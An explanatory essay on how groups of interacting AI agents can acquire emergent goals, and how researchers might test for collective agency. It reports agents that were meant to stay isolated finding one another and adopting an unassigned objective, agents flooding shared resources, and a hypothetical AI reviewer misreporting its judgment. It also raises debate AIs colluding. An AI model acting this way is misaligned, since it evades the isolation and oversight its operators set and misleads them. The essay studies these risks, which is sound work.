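# Emergent goals in groups of interacting AI systems, and why they could be dangerous

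## What is a goal that belongs to a group of AI systems?

An emergent goal of a group of AI systems is an aim evident in the group's behaviour that nobody set and no member would have pursued alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, then deploy them where they interact with one another. This matters for AI safety because a group whose members have all passed their tests may still work towards something its owners do not want. To tell when that has happened, we need to define what it means for a group to have a goal.

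### Agents, groups and emergence

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, with tools, to complete a task. Present-day agents are usually built around a large language model, a program that produces text. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes how they usually work: the model writes an instruction, a tool such as an online service or specialised software carries it out, and the result comes back in a form the model can use for its next step. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. A traveller who sends an agent to find a cheap flight is a principal, and so is the airline whose agent sets the fare.

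Those two agents already form a multi-agent system, a group of AI agents that affect one another through messages, shared resources or shared records. They serve different principals, and neither needs to know the other exists. Such systems can grow large very quickly, because software is easy to copy and a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running copies.

A property is emergent if the whole system has it but none of its parts do. For example, agents spread over a large area can deadlock, each waiting for another to move first. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that this can happen even when every agent is demonstrably safe on its own. Inspecting a single agent would not reveal the deadlock, because it lies in how the agents wait for one another.

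Some definitions ask for more. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) cites one on which nobody could predict an emergent property from the parts, or reduce it to them. That standard is too strict for safety work, since a patient engineer can predict many deadlocks and would still like a word for them. Hammond and colleagues use the weaker sense with one restriction, that the behaviour must be more than an accumulation of what the parts do. A thousand agents that each send one e-mail send a thousand e-mails, and nothing has emerged. (AI researchers also call an ability "emergent" when large models have it and small ones lack it. That usage concerns the size of one model and has no bearing here.)

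### When a goal is worth ascribing

People readily say that a country wants a port or that a company is after its rival's customers. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, describe such statements as approximations that help people predict what happens next. The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the only test for ascribing a goal to something whether doing so predicts its behaviour, and Jørgensen and colleagues adopt this rule.

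Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will do what it was built to do, as we do when we predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but an opponent who assumes that the computer wants to win, and sees that it would lose a rook by taking the knight, can predict that it will leave the knight alone.

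The rule can apply to groups because it sets no direct condition on what is inside a system. Any system that people can predict in this way counts, "whatever its innards", in the words of his later *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988).

One objection is that the rule counts everything as having a goal. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent whose only desire is to stay where it is. Dennett replied that we learn nothing by ascribing this desire to the lectern, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to fit. Jørgensen and colleagues make the same point mathematically. Anything maximises a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) if the function gives every outcome the same score. Because that description is always true, it is uninformative, so they exclude such trivial goals and base a formal test of collective agency on the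 remaining ones.

An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. This answers the objection that, on this view, goals exist only for observers who can't follow the physics. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict Wall Street particle by particle. They would still miss that a broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless different movements of the fingers or vocal cords, and the market will carry on in the same way afterwards. Similarly, if many different combinations of actions by a group's members lead to the same end, an observer who identifies the end learns something that a list of the actions leaves out.

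Because the rule concerns behaviour and not its causes, a goal that fits everything observed so far may fail to predict what the group does in new conditions. This weakness matters for safety because accidents happen in new conditions. An attributed goal is therefore trustworthy only if it correctly predicts behaviour in situations that nobody used to formulate it.

### The termite mound

A colony of one or two million termites can build a mound five metres high, according to National Geographic, with no termite in charge. The naturalist Eugène Marais thought there had to be a plan somewhere. In a passage reproduced on the website Journey to Forever, he described driving a steel plate through a breach in a nest so that the builders on either side could have no contact with each other. He reported that the two halves of the repair matched perfectly.

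Controlled experiments suggest a simpler explanation, at least for the first stages of building, which is that termites drop pellets where water evaporates fastest. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, put small groups of termites on a thin disc of damp clay with two small clay pillars in the middle. They supplied loose pellets that carried no building pheromone and used video to track every pellet that a termite picked up or put down. The termites picked up pellets all over the disc and dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and along the disc's edge. A pillar's tip is both its highest and its most curved part, so the researchers separated height from curvature by running further trials with a wall of even height. In 7 of these 11 trials, the pellets gathered at the wall's two ends, where the surface curves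 most. The pillar tips, the disc's edge and the ends of the wall were all places where water evaporated fastest.

A termite can do its share by dropping its pellet where a local cue is strong. The growing structure then supplies the cue for the next termite. The zoologist Grassé named this kind of coordination through traces in the environment stigmergy. Hammond and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to credit one termite with the aim of building a mound, yet ascribing that aim to the whole colony could predict its behavior very well. Someone who attributes to the colony the goal of a closed mound will predict that a hole gets filled, without knowing which termites will fill it or anything about evaporation.

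The same experiments also show the limit of attributing a goal to the group. On discs with no pillars or wall, the termites dropped most of their pellets along the edge, where damp clay met dry plastic. We would expect this from the evaporation rule, but not particularly from the goal of building a nest. A goal can predict a group's behavior well in the conditions where the group normally lives but fail in other conditions, where we have to go back to the mechanism.

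### Aggregate outcome, shared goal, group-level goal

When many agents together produce something that nobody ordered, it is tempting to say that the group wanted it. Often that is a mistake.

An *aggregate outcome* is a result of many separate choices that can occur without any member or group aiming at it. Suppose that thousands of people each tell an AI agent to book a restaurant table the moment Friday's tables become available. The agents all send their requests in the same second, and the booking site crashes, though no agent was trying to crash it. If the restaurants start releasing tables at random times, the site stops crashing, and no agent does anything to make it crash again.

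A *shared goal* is a goal that members come to hold through their interaction, though nobody assigned it. Suppose a software firm gives each of twenty coding agents a different bug to fix and a shared file for notes. One agent writes in the file that nothing must slow down the test server. Others read and repeat the note, and by evening most are holding back their fixes to keep the server free. An investigator could find this goal in the individual agents, for instance in the reasoning each writes before acting. The goal is still emergent, because an agent working alone on its bug would never have had it.

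A group has a *group-level goal* when we can predict what it does by treating it as pursuing that goal, even though no single member holds it. For example, a shop might run its customer service with three agents that keep adjusting their behavior to improve their scores. The first answers customers and scores well for short conversations. The second sorts customers into queues and scores well when most customers have a short wait. The third writes the help pages and scores well when few readers come back with questions. Refund requests take a long time to handle and lead to more questions, so the first agent learns to close them early, the second learns to put them in a separate queue, and the third learns to leave the refund form off the help pages. None of the agents has a goal about refunds, but a customer who assumes the whole system is trying to avoid them will predict its behavior fairly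 well. If the shop then adds a refund button and the agents' adjustments soon make it just as hard to use, that assumption will have correctly predicted the system's behavior in a new situation.

Without that last step, the missing refunds could be a by-product, like the crashed booking site. Miehling and colleagues build a similar requirement into their definition of agency: a system must act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and change its behaviour when that relationship changes. They exclude thermostats, which fail the last condition, though Dennett was willing to admit them as a degenerate case. The stricter view is more useful for groups of AI agents, because people who find a harmful result want to know whether it will return by another route once they block the first.

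### The moderation bots

Hammond and colleagues, in their discussion of emergent goals, give an example that is harder to classify. A large social network runs a group of moderation bots, each with the task of either increasing user engagement or filtering out unwelcome content. Together the bots could subtly and systematically shift users' political views, although no bot was given a task about politics.

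The drift in opinion is not a shared goal, since no bot ever acquires a political aim. The example doesn't settle which of the other two possibilities applies. Perhaps opinion drifts toward one political camp because its angry posts draw more clicks and the engagement bots promote them. In that case the drift is an aggregate outcome, and it would reverse as soon as the other camp wrote the angrier posts.

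The story could also be that users who think alike are easier to serve, because they click on and complain about the same things. The engagement bots would then benefit when the filters cut users off from opposing views, and the filtering bots would benefit when the promoted posts made users more alike. If a news event made users' opinions diverge, the bots' separate adjustments would make them converge again. In this version, "the system works to make its users think alike" is a real prediction, and it is fair to say the group has that goal.

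The word "systematically" suggests that Hammond and colleagues had something like the second version in mind. But a steady drift is weak evidence for it, because by-products can be steady too. Until someone has seen how the bots respond to a disturbance, it is safer to call the drift an aggregate outcome. Users may suffer equally in either version, but changing which posts the site promotes might end the drift in the first, while in the second the bots would probably return to it.

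### Goals and capabilities

Hammond and colleagues use *emergent agency* to mean the appearance of qualitatively different goals or capabilities when innocuous, independent systems combine. They apply the term only to the collective, and classify new habits that a single agent picks up because other agents are around under selection pressures. Their definition therefore fits a goal of the group as a whole more clearly than a goal its members share.

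A group of AI systems can have an emergent capability, meaning something the group can do but no member can, without having an emergent goal. One example joins three narrow AI systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals, into a loop of testing and improvement that could design dangerous new compounds far beyond the reach of any of the three. The loop doesn't need a goal of its own to do this. It may simply pursue what its user asks for, whether a medicine or a poison. A group can also have an emergent goal but little ability to reach it, like a customer-service system that tends to resist refunds but still pays most of them. An experiment in which a team of agents solves a problem that no member can solve alone is therefore evidence of an emergent capability, but it doesn't show whether the team has an emergent goal.

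### From AI services to AI agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued against the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent with one overriding aim. He expected general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each focused on its own task, and he thought it strange to assume that such a collection must amount to a single agent. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one set. Rational agents that interact can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another possible one. A client can also take a question to one service and then to its competitor, a choice the client wouldn't have if the two were a single entity.

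These arguments show that a group need not become an agent, but they do not rule it out. Drexler noted that evolution had produced powerful agents out of lesser systems, so he considered the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour "a real concern" and called for research into how coupled services might come to behave like agents.

Six years later, in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published a report by Hammond and colleagues that included the subject, under the name "emergent agency", as one of seven risk factors. They called their discussion of it quite speculative, and it was the only risk in the report for which they had no case study. They cited a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central control, but they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced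 agents, such as those based on language models. That changed in July 2026. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another, and many of them took up a common objective that nobody had assigned.

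## How can a group's goal be told apart from a side effect?

Telling a group's goal apart from a side effect requires changing the group's circumstances and checking whether the supposed goal still predicts what the group does. Jørgensen and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical test of collective agency, which starts from a definition of a single agent.

### What counts as an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe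 were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way from its choice. A mouse that wants cheese will choose right, but so will a mouse that always turns right. To tell them apart, an experimenter can put the cheese on the left most of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left. It will also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The mouse needs the chance to learn because moving the cheese once, without warning, would reveal only its habits.

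Jørgensen and colleagues state the idea in terms of best responses. Let *c* be a complete setting of an agent's surroundings, which includes how the world reacts to its actions and what policies everyone else follows. Something is an agent if there is a utility function *U* for which its policy *s* satisfies

*s* ∈ argmax over *s′* of E[*U* | *s′*, *c*], for every *c*.

This means that no other policy open to the agent would give it a higher expected utility, whatever the surroundings *c*. The condition is strict mainly because it must hold for every *c*. It is easy to find a utility function that makes one action look sensible, but much harder to find one that accounts for how a system reacts to every change.

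### When one agent can stand in for many

To apply this to a group, we need two causal models. The detailed model contains every member, with what each observes, wants and can do. The simple model replaces several members with a single agent. Two translations connect the models. The first, τ, summarises detailed results in the simple model's terms, for instance by turning a thousand votes into one national decision. The second, ω, turns a change to the real group into a change in the simple model. For example, a tax on individual citizens might become a change in what their country wants.

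The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if, for every change *y* that ω covers,

P(τ(*V*); *y*) = P\*(*V*\*; ω(*y*)).

Here *V* stands for the results in the detailed model, *V*\* for the results in the simple one, and the semicolon means "after this change". The left side describes what happens if we change the real group, let its members settle into their new policies and then summarise the results. The right side describes what happens if we first translate the change into the simple model and let the single imagined agent respond to it. Both sides must give the same probabilities, or the same set of possibilities if the members could settle in more than one way. The test includes the case of no change, so the simple model must also fit the undisturbed group. The group is a collective agent if a simple model passes this test and its stand-in for the group meets the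 definition of an agent.

A shared goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to pass this test. Suppose that two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive two points if they both choose 1, one point if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because an agent that switches alone gets nothing instead of one point. The pair fails the test because it has two possible outcomes, while the single agent has one. The pair passes if each agent assumes that the other will adjust to its choice, since both then pick 1. Whether members with a shared goal form a collective agent therefore also depends on how each member reasons about the others.

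### The actor and the critic

One common design in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, has two parts with different aims, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action, which leads to a state of the world that may bring a reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction, whatever the true reward turns out to be. The critic's aim is to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the true reward, regardless of how high that reward is.

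Suppose the actor can go left or right, and the world can end up bright or dark. Going left makes the world bright 20% of the time, and going right makes it bright 80% of the time. A bright world gives one point 90% of the time, and a dark world gives one point 10% of the time. The critic's most accurate prediction is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for going left and 0.74 for going right, so the actor goes right. If we swap the reward probabilities for bright and dark worlds, the accurate predictions swap too, and the actor goes left once the critic has learned them. In both cases the pair acts as a single agent would if it were maximizing true reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all such probabilities, and that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the pair.

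Kenton and colleagues had already drawn the system both as two agents and as one, without showing what justified drawing it as one. Whether it is one agent or two matters for safety because an established method for reading incentives off such diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state of the world. If we hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor will keep choosing the same action however the world changes. An engineer who checked each part separately would find no incentive to steer the world, even though the pair steers it.

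Engineers build actor-critic systems to gain reward, so the group's goal here is one they want. The proof covers changes to the world and to the actor's choice, but not changes to the critic, because the simple model leaves the critic out. If someone tampered with the critic so that it rated the worse action higher, the actor would choose that action and the pair would stop maximising reward. The goal therefore predicts how the pair responds to new surroundings, but is little help in predicting what happens when one of its parts breaks.

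### Members that never adjust

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result that could help a safety engineer show in advance that a group cannot become a collective agent. They call an agent non-trivial if its policy differs between at least two settings of its surroundings. If each member behind the stand-in agent keeps its own policy the same in every setting, the stand-in is not a non-trivial agent. The members may still react to what they observe, as a thermostat does, as long as their rules for reacting don't change between settings.

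The result also requires that every setting of the simple model correspond to something one could do to the real group, and that the translation keep the members' different observations distinct. Given the first condition, any two settings of the simple model can be produced in the real group. The members follow the same rules in both, so they respond to the same observations in the same way. Because the translation merges no observations, the stand-in also responds in the same way in both settings, so it cannot be a non-trivial agent, which would have to respond differently to at least one observation.

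The translation must not merge observations, because merging them can make a fixed policy look as if it has changed. Suppose an automatic street stall offers umbrellas in the rain and cold drinks in the heat, and an observer records both kinds of day as "bad weather". If the climate shifts from mostly rain to mostly heat, the stall's usual response to "bad weather" will shift from umbrellas to drinks. The observer will think the stall has changed its policy to suit its customers, although its program is the same.

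Whether the theorem covers a group of language models may depend on how an analyst describes their policies. Developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they deploy it, but fixed weights do not guarantee a fixed policy. As Miehling and colleagues point out, a language model adapts through context: its responses depend on what it has read earlier in the session. An analyst can treat this as a changing policy or as one fixed policy that reacts to a long input. If the analyst treats the policy as fixed, the theorem may apply, in which case the group will not count as a non-trivial agent however purposefully it behaves.

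The origin of the policies also matters. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat cannot adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, but that its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. They therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, and do the same for a trained AI system and its training. A group whose members learned to work together could keep pursuing a goal from their training even if no member still adapts. The theorem is useful for groups of simple controllers, but it offers little reassurance about groups of language models.

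### Goals that fit anything

A well-known problem in research that tries to infer goals from behaviour is that many utility functions usually fit the same actions. The extreme case is the constant utility function, which fits any behaviour because it scores every outcome the same.

The requirement that a non-trivial agent must change its policy somewhere rules out Dennett's lectern and the rock. Taken literally, though, it does not rule out the constant utility function. A group might react to each change in its circumstances according to an arbitrary list. Its policy varies, and every reaction is a best response under a constant utility function, so the group qualifies as a non-trivial agent even though that function gives it no preference among outcomes. Someone could call the list a simple model of the group and meet every formal condition without having found a goal.

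The proposed goal should also have to predict how the group will react to changes. A useful goal rules out some reactions. For example, the claim that the shop's customer-service system aims to avoid refunds is false if adding a refund button permanently increases them. An investigator should therefore choose the utility function first, then test it against changes that weren't used to choose it. The more reactions the goal rules out, the stronger the evidence for it when the group reacts in one of the few remaining ways.

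### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues tried their framework on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If *q* is a country's own pollution and *Q* is the total for all five, a citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. In words, citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. The researchers then lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone.

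The study compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Median voting adopts the middle vote. The random-dictator rule lets one randomly drawn citizen in each country decide.

In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 more sets. Their baseline was to predict that the changes would make no difference. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

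| | VCG | Median voting | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error with countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Difference from baseline | 95% lower | 89% lower | 9% higher |

The VCG result follows from algebra. Adding utility functions of this form gives another of the same form, so the country is exactly an agent whose preferences are the sum of its citizens' preferences. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect estimates. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its low error is more interesting. Under the random-dictator rule, pollution depends heavily on which citizen is drawn, which the network cannot predict from the citizens' preferences.

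The low errors are weaker evidence of agency than they look. In the simple model, a country's pollution is

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*,

where α is the country's taste for pollution and δ its dislike of the world total, each relative to *b*. The researchers estimated δ separately and let the network choose α afresh for every set of changes. But whatever the countries actually emit, there is a value of α that fits, namely 2(*q* + δ*Q*). The network also saw the changes to all 1,000 citizens, foreigners included. It could therefore have predicted pollution well even if no country behaved like an agent, as long as pollution depended on the citizens' preferences in some regular way.

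A harder test would give the network data on only a country's own citizens when it estimates that country's preferences. The assumed national goal would then have to predict how the country responds when its neighbours change. Training a second network to predict pollution directly, without modelling countries as agents, would also help show whether assuming a goal improves the predictions at all. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept. It shows how to set up such a test, but not yet that the test can distinguish a collective agent from a group that is merely predictable.

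### A guessing game for language models

Another approach measures whether a group is more than a collection of individuals, rather than whether it has a goal. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents played a guessing game. In each round, every agent named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses in the same way, the total falls too far, and the group can swing back and forth without hitting the target. The group does better if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

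All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Riedl set up 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt gave each agent a character as well, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the characters and told each agent to consider what the others might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

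The measurements rest on synergy, which is information that several things carry together and none carries alone. Suppose that two people each toss a coin and a lamp lights up if the coins show different faces. Either coin on its own tells us nothing about the lamp, but the two together tell us everything. The opposite is redundancy, as when two people hold copies of the same letter. One of Riedl's measures is

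*I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

*I* is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. *V*ₜ is how far the group's total is from the target in round *t*, and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess in that round, measured from an equal share of the target. The score is positive if the group's present error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each member's guess provides separately. A negative score is inconclusive because if all ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times. A separate measure captures what two agents' present guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses.

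The first measure averaged above zero under all three prompts, but only about 3.5% of the individual groups passed a test that 5% would pass by chance alone. The evidence for synergy therefore comes from pooling hundreds of groups, and an investigator could not have used this measure to tell whether a particular group had it. The measure on pairs picked out more groups, with 37% under the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the instruction to think about others.

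With that instruction, agents settled into more distinct roles, and some consistently guessed higher than others. One reasoned that others might pick 4 or 5, or 7 or 8, and so chose 6. This was the only prompt under which three agents' guesses together gave much information about the group's next error. But a third agent added almost no information beyond the best pair, which suggests that the agents were mainly aligning with the shared feedback and had not formed an intricate division of labour. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with both did better.

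The checks on these results conflict. In one, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and looked for synergy between pairs. After he removed steady trends over time, synergy remained under the plain and persona prompts and vanished under the third prompt. When he instead removed what a simulated group of simple midpoint-guessers would have done, synergy remained only under the third. The second correction is stricter because it removes everything the agents could do without coordination. Even so, it is worrying that two reasonable corrections lead to opposite conclusions about which groups have synergy.

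Results varied among groups built on four other models. Groups using the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved the game at most 14% of the time and mostly swung between too high and too low. Groups using the three larger models solved 51% to 75% of games, depending on the prompt, and most of the tests for synergy were positive.

Synergy is also a poor indicator of whether a group has a goal. The coins and the lamp have as much synergy as two coins can, but they have no goal. A group can also have a goal and little synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can supply only redundant information. If a thousand copies of one model all took up the same unassigned objective and acted on it in the same way, they would share a goal but have almost no synergy. In the guessing game, the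 experimenter gave the agents both their goal and the advice to complement one another. The experiment shows that a prompt can turn separate agents into a more tightly connected group, but it does not show a group acquiring a goal of its own.

### Disturbing the whole group

Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in recorded behaviour does not show what would happen if someone intervened. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so we can attribute the differences between the groups to the prompts. But a test for a goal also requires disturbing a group mid-game to see whether it returns to its course, which he did not do.

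Experiments that do intervene often change one agent and watch another. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, a replication study from 2026, agents could store entries where others might find them. When a listing showed an agent another agent's entry, the agent read it in 213 of 215 runs of one version of the experiment and in 280 of 286 runs of another. The study shows by intervention that what one agent wrote changed what another did. A collective agent needs this kind of influence between its members, but two agents can influence each other without a joint aim.

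We also can't predict what a group will do by adding up the influence between pairs of agents. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, gave agents opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured how far each moved towards a single neighbour. Agents built on DeepSeek's model moved the most and those built on Anthropic's Claude the least. When six agents held a written discussion, the order reversed. The Claude groups converged to a final spread of about 3 points, while the DeepSeek groups stayed divided by roughly 60 points or more. Yang could predict which groups would converge only by measuring how an agent responds to several others at once.

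The same study shows how a group can look goal-directed when it isn't. Yang asked groups what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, starting some with an average guess of 15 and others with 90. Groups built on the Qwen model ended up at about 71 either way. A single copy of the model also answers 71 when alone, so the result doesn't show that the group was steering towards that number. On debatable questions such as remote work, the groups' final opinions did depend on where they started, as one would expect if the agents were averaging one another's views. Returning to the same result after a disturbance is therefore weak evidence of a group-level goal until someone has checked what the members do alone.

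Neither the voting simulation nor the guessing game examined a group in actual use. Records of such groups do exist. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, a 2026 evaluation framework, measures coordination in the archive of MoltBook, a large population of language-model agents in a natural setting. Researchers can see from an archive who responded to whom, but they can't change the circumstances to see what the population would have done instead.

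Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their framework on groups of language models, such as to check whether two AI systems meant to argue against each other for a human judge have begun to work together, but they have not yet tried this. One difficulty is that their models describe groups whose members have settled into stable policies, while agents that keep learning from one another can cycle without ever settling. The number of interventions is another difficulty. The simulation used 1,500 sets of changes to train and test its model of five countries, and an operator could hardly disturb a working group of agents that many times without stopping its work.

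## How can harmless parts add up to a system with a different aim?

Engineers built the actor and the critic to gain reward as a pair, so together they steer the world, although neither has an incentive to. Groups can also do things that nobody built them to do, even if no agent persuades another of anything. The cause can be the rule that combines the agents' decisions, or what each agent stands to gain.

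### Three reviewers and a deletion

Suppose a company lets an AI agent delete old customer records if three conditions hold: nobody needs the records any more, a working backup exists, and the law allows the deletion. Three AI reviewers judge whether the conditions hold. Each reviewer rejects a different condition, so each opposes the deletion.

| | Nobody needs them | A backup exists | The law allows it | Delete? |
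|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's software counts the votes on each condition and deletes the records when all three pass, it will delete them even though all three reviewers oppose deletion. An engineer who questioned the reviewers one at a time would find each of them sensible.

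In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Pettit (2003) gave an example with the same pattern of votes. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay, but each worker doubts a different one of these conditions. Pettit was generalising a puzzle that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager had found in courts, where a majority of judges can support each finding needed to hold a defendant liable even though most of them think the defendant is not liable.

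Groups in this position can follow their members' views on every question and risk contradicting themselves, or keep their views consistent and risk doing what every member rejects. Christian List and Pettit proved that no voting method that treats all members and all questions alike can always avoid this choice. The problem can also arise when the votes are months apart. A panel that settles one question in March and another in June may find in September that its earlier decisions dictate the answer to a third. AI reviewers that must follow a log of precedents could reach a decision this way that none of them would make if they considered the question on its own.

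When an action requires all *K* conditions on a simple list to hold, the problem can be solved by requiring more than 1 − 1/*K* of the reviewers to support each condition. If all *n* reviewers oppose the action, each rejects at least one condition, so at least one condition receives *n*/*K* or more rejections and fails. With three conditions and three reviewers, each condition needs unanimous support. More complicated decision rules often have no such remedy, because any method that gives all reviewers an equal say will overturn a unanimous view for some pattern of votes.

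A reviewer that foresees the result can also prevent it by misreporting its view. If reviewer A falsely denies that a backup exists, that condition fails by two votes to one and the records survive. But the panel now officially holds that there is no backup, which most of its members don't believe. A voting rule that keeps the panel consistent can therefore give its members a reason to misreport their judgments.

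Pettit concluded that groups that hold themselves to consistency have minds of their own. He and List later built an argument on voting theory, but Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that its axioms are not natural either as descriptions of how groups judge or as norms for how they should. This objection does not affect the example of the reviewers, since anyone can count the votes, but the example shows only that a group can reach a judgment that no member holds, which is a smaller claim than Pettit's. To have a goal, the panel would also have to keep finding ways to delete records after someone changed the conditions or the reviewers, and nothing in the voting rule would make it do that.

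### Ten agents and a shared service

Even without a vote, incentives can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose ten agents, each working for a different principal, share an online database. Each may take one extra unit of capacity. The unit is worth 3 to the agent's principal, but taking it slows the database for everyone, so each of the ten principals loses 0.5.

If *k* of the other agents take a unit, an agent that also takes one earns its principal 3 − 0.5(*k* + 1), and an agent that holds back earns −0.5*k*. Taking the unit is better by 2.5 whatever *k* is. So all ten take one, and each principal gets 3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2, instead of the 0 each would get if every agent held back. A single principal cannot fix this by making its own agent more considerate, because if only that agent holds back, its principal gets −4.5.

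The slow database results from the agents' combined actions. Each agent's goal is to serve its principal, and that goal explains everything it does. If the database's owner charged 3 for each extra unit, an agent would lose 0.5 by taking one, so all ten would stop. A group that aimed to overload the database would look for a way around the charge, but these agents have no reason to.

Real agents do flood shared systems with requests. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic blames such failures partly on how similar its agents are. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave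 their first code branch the same name. When copies of one model face the same situation and one makes a bad decision, the others probably will too.

Agents can also harm a group by leaving something undone. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, asked three agents to divide up a project with three steps, two of which offered low rewards for the time they took. The prompt warned that the project would fail if any step was still unclaimed after five rounds. It failed in all three runs because the agents put off claiming the less rewarding steps, hoping another agent would take them. The prompt had also told the agents to seek rewards eagerly, so the result reflects the incentives more than the agents' default behavior.

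### Alignment one agent at a time

All ten agents on the database do exactly what their principals want, and the principals are worse off for it. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, therefore measure two kinds of alignment separately. The first is individual alignment, which compares one agent with its principal. After rescaling the agent's utility function *u* and the principal's *û* so that they are comparable, it is

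1 − ½‖*û* − *u*‖,

where the bars stand for the distance between the two functions. The score is 1 if agent and principal have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. Collective alignment compares the agents with one another. It measures how far each agent's preferences lie from those of an imaginary agent that cares only about everyone's average welfare. The score is 1 if all the agents want the same thing and 0 if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

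In the database example, individual alignment is 1 for every agent. Collective alignment is about 0.02 if we weight every combination of choices equally. Testing each agent against its own principal would produce ten perfect scores and miss the problem.

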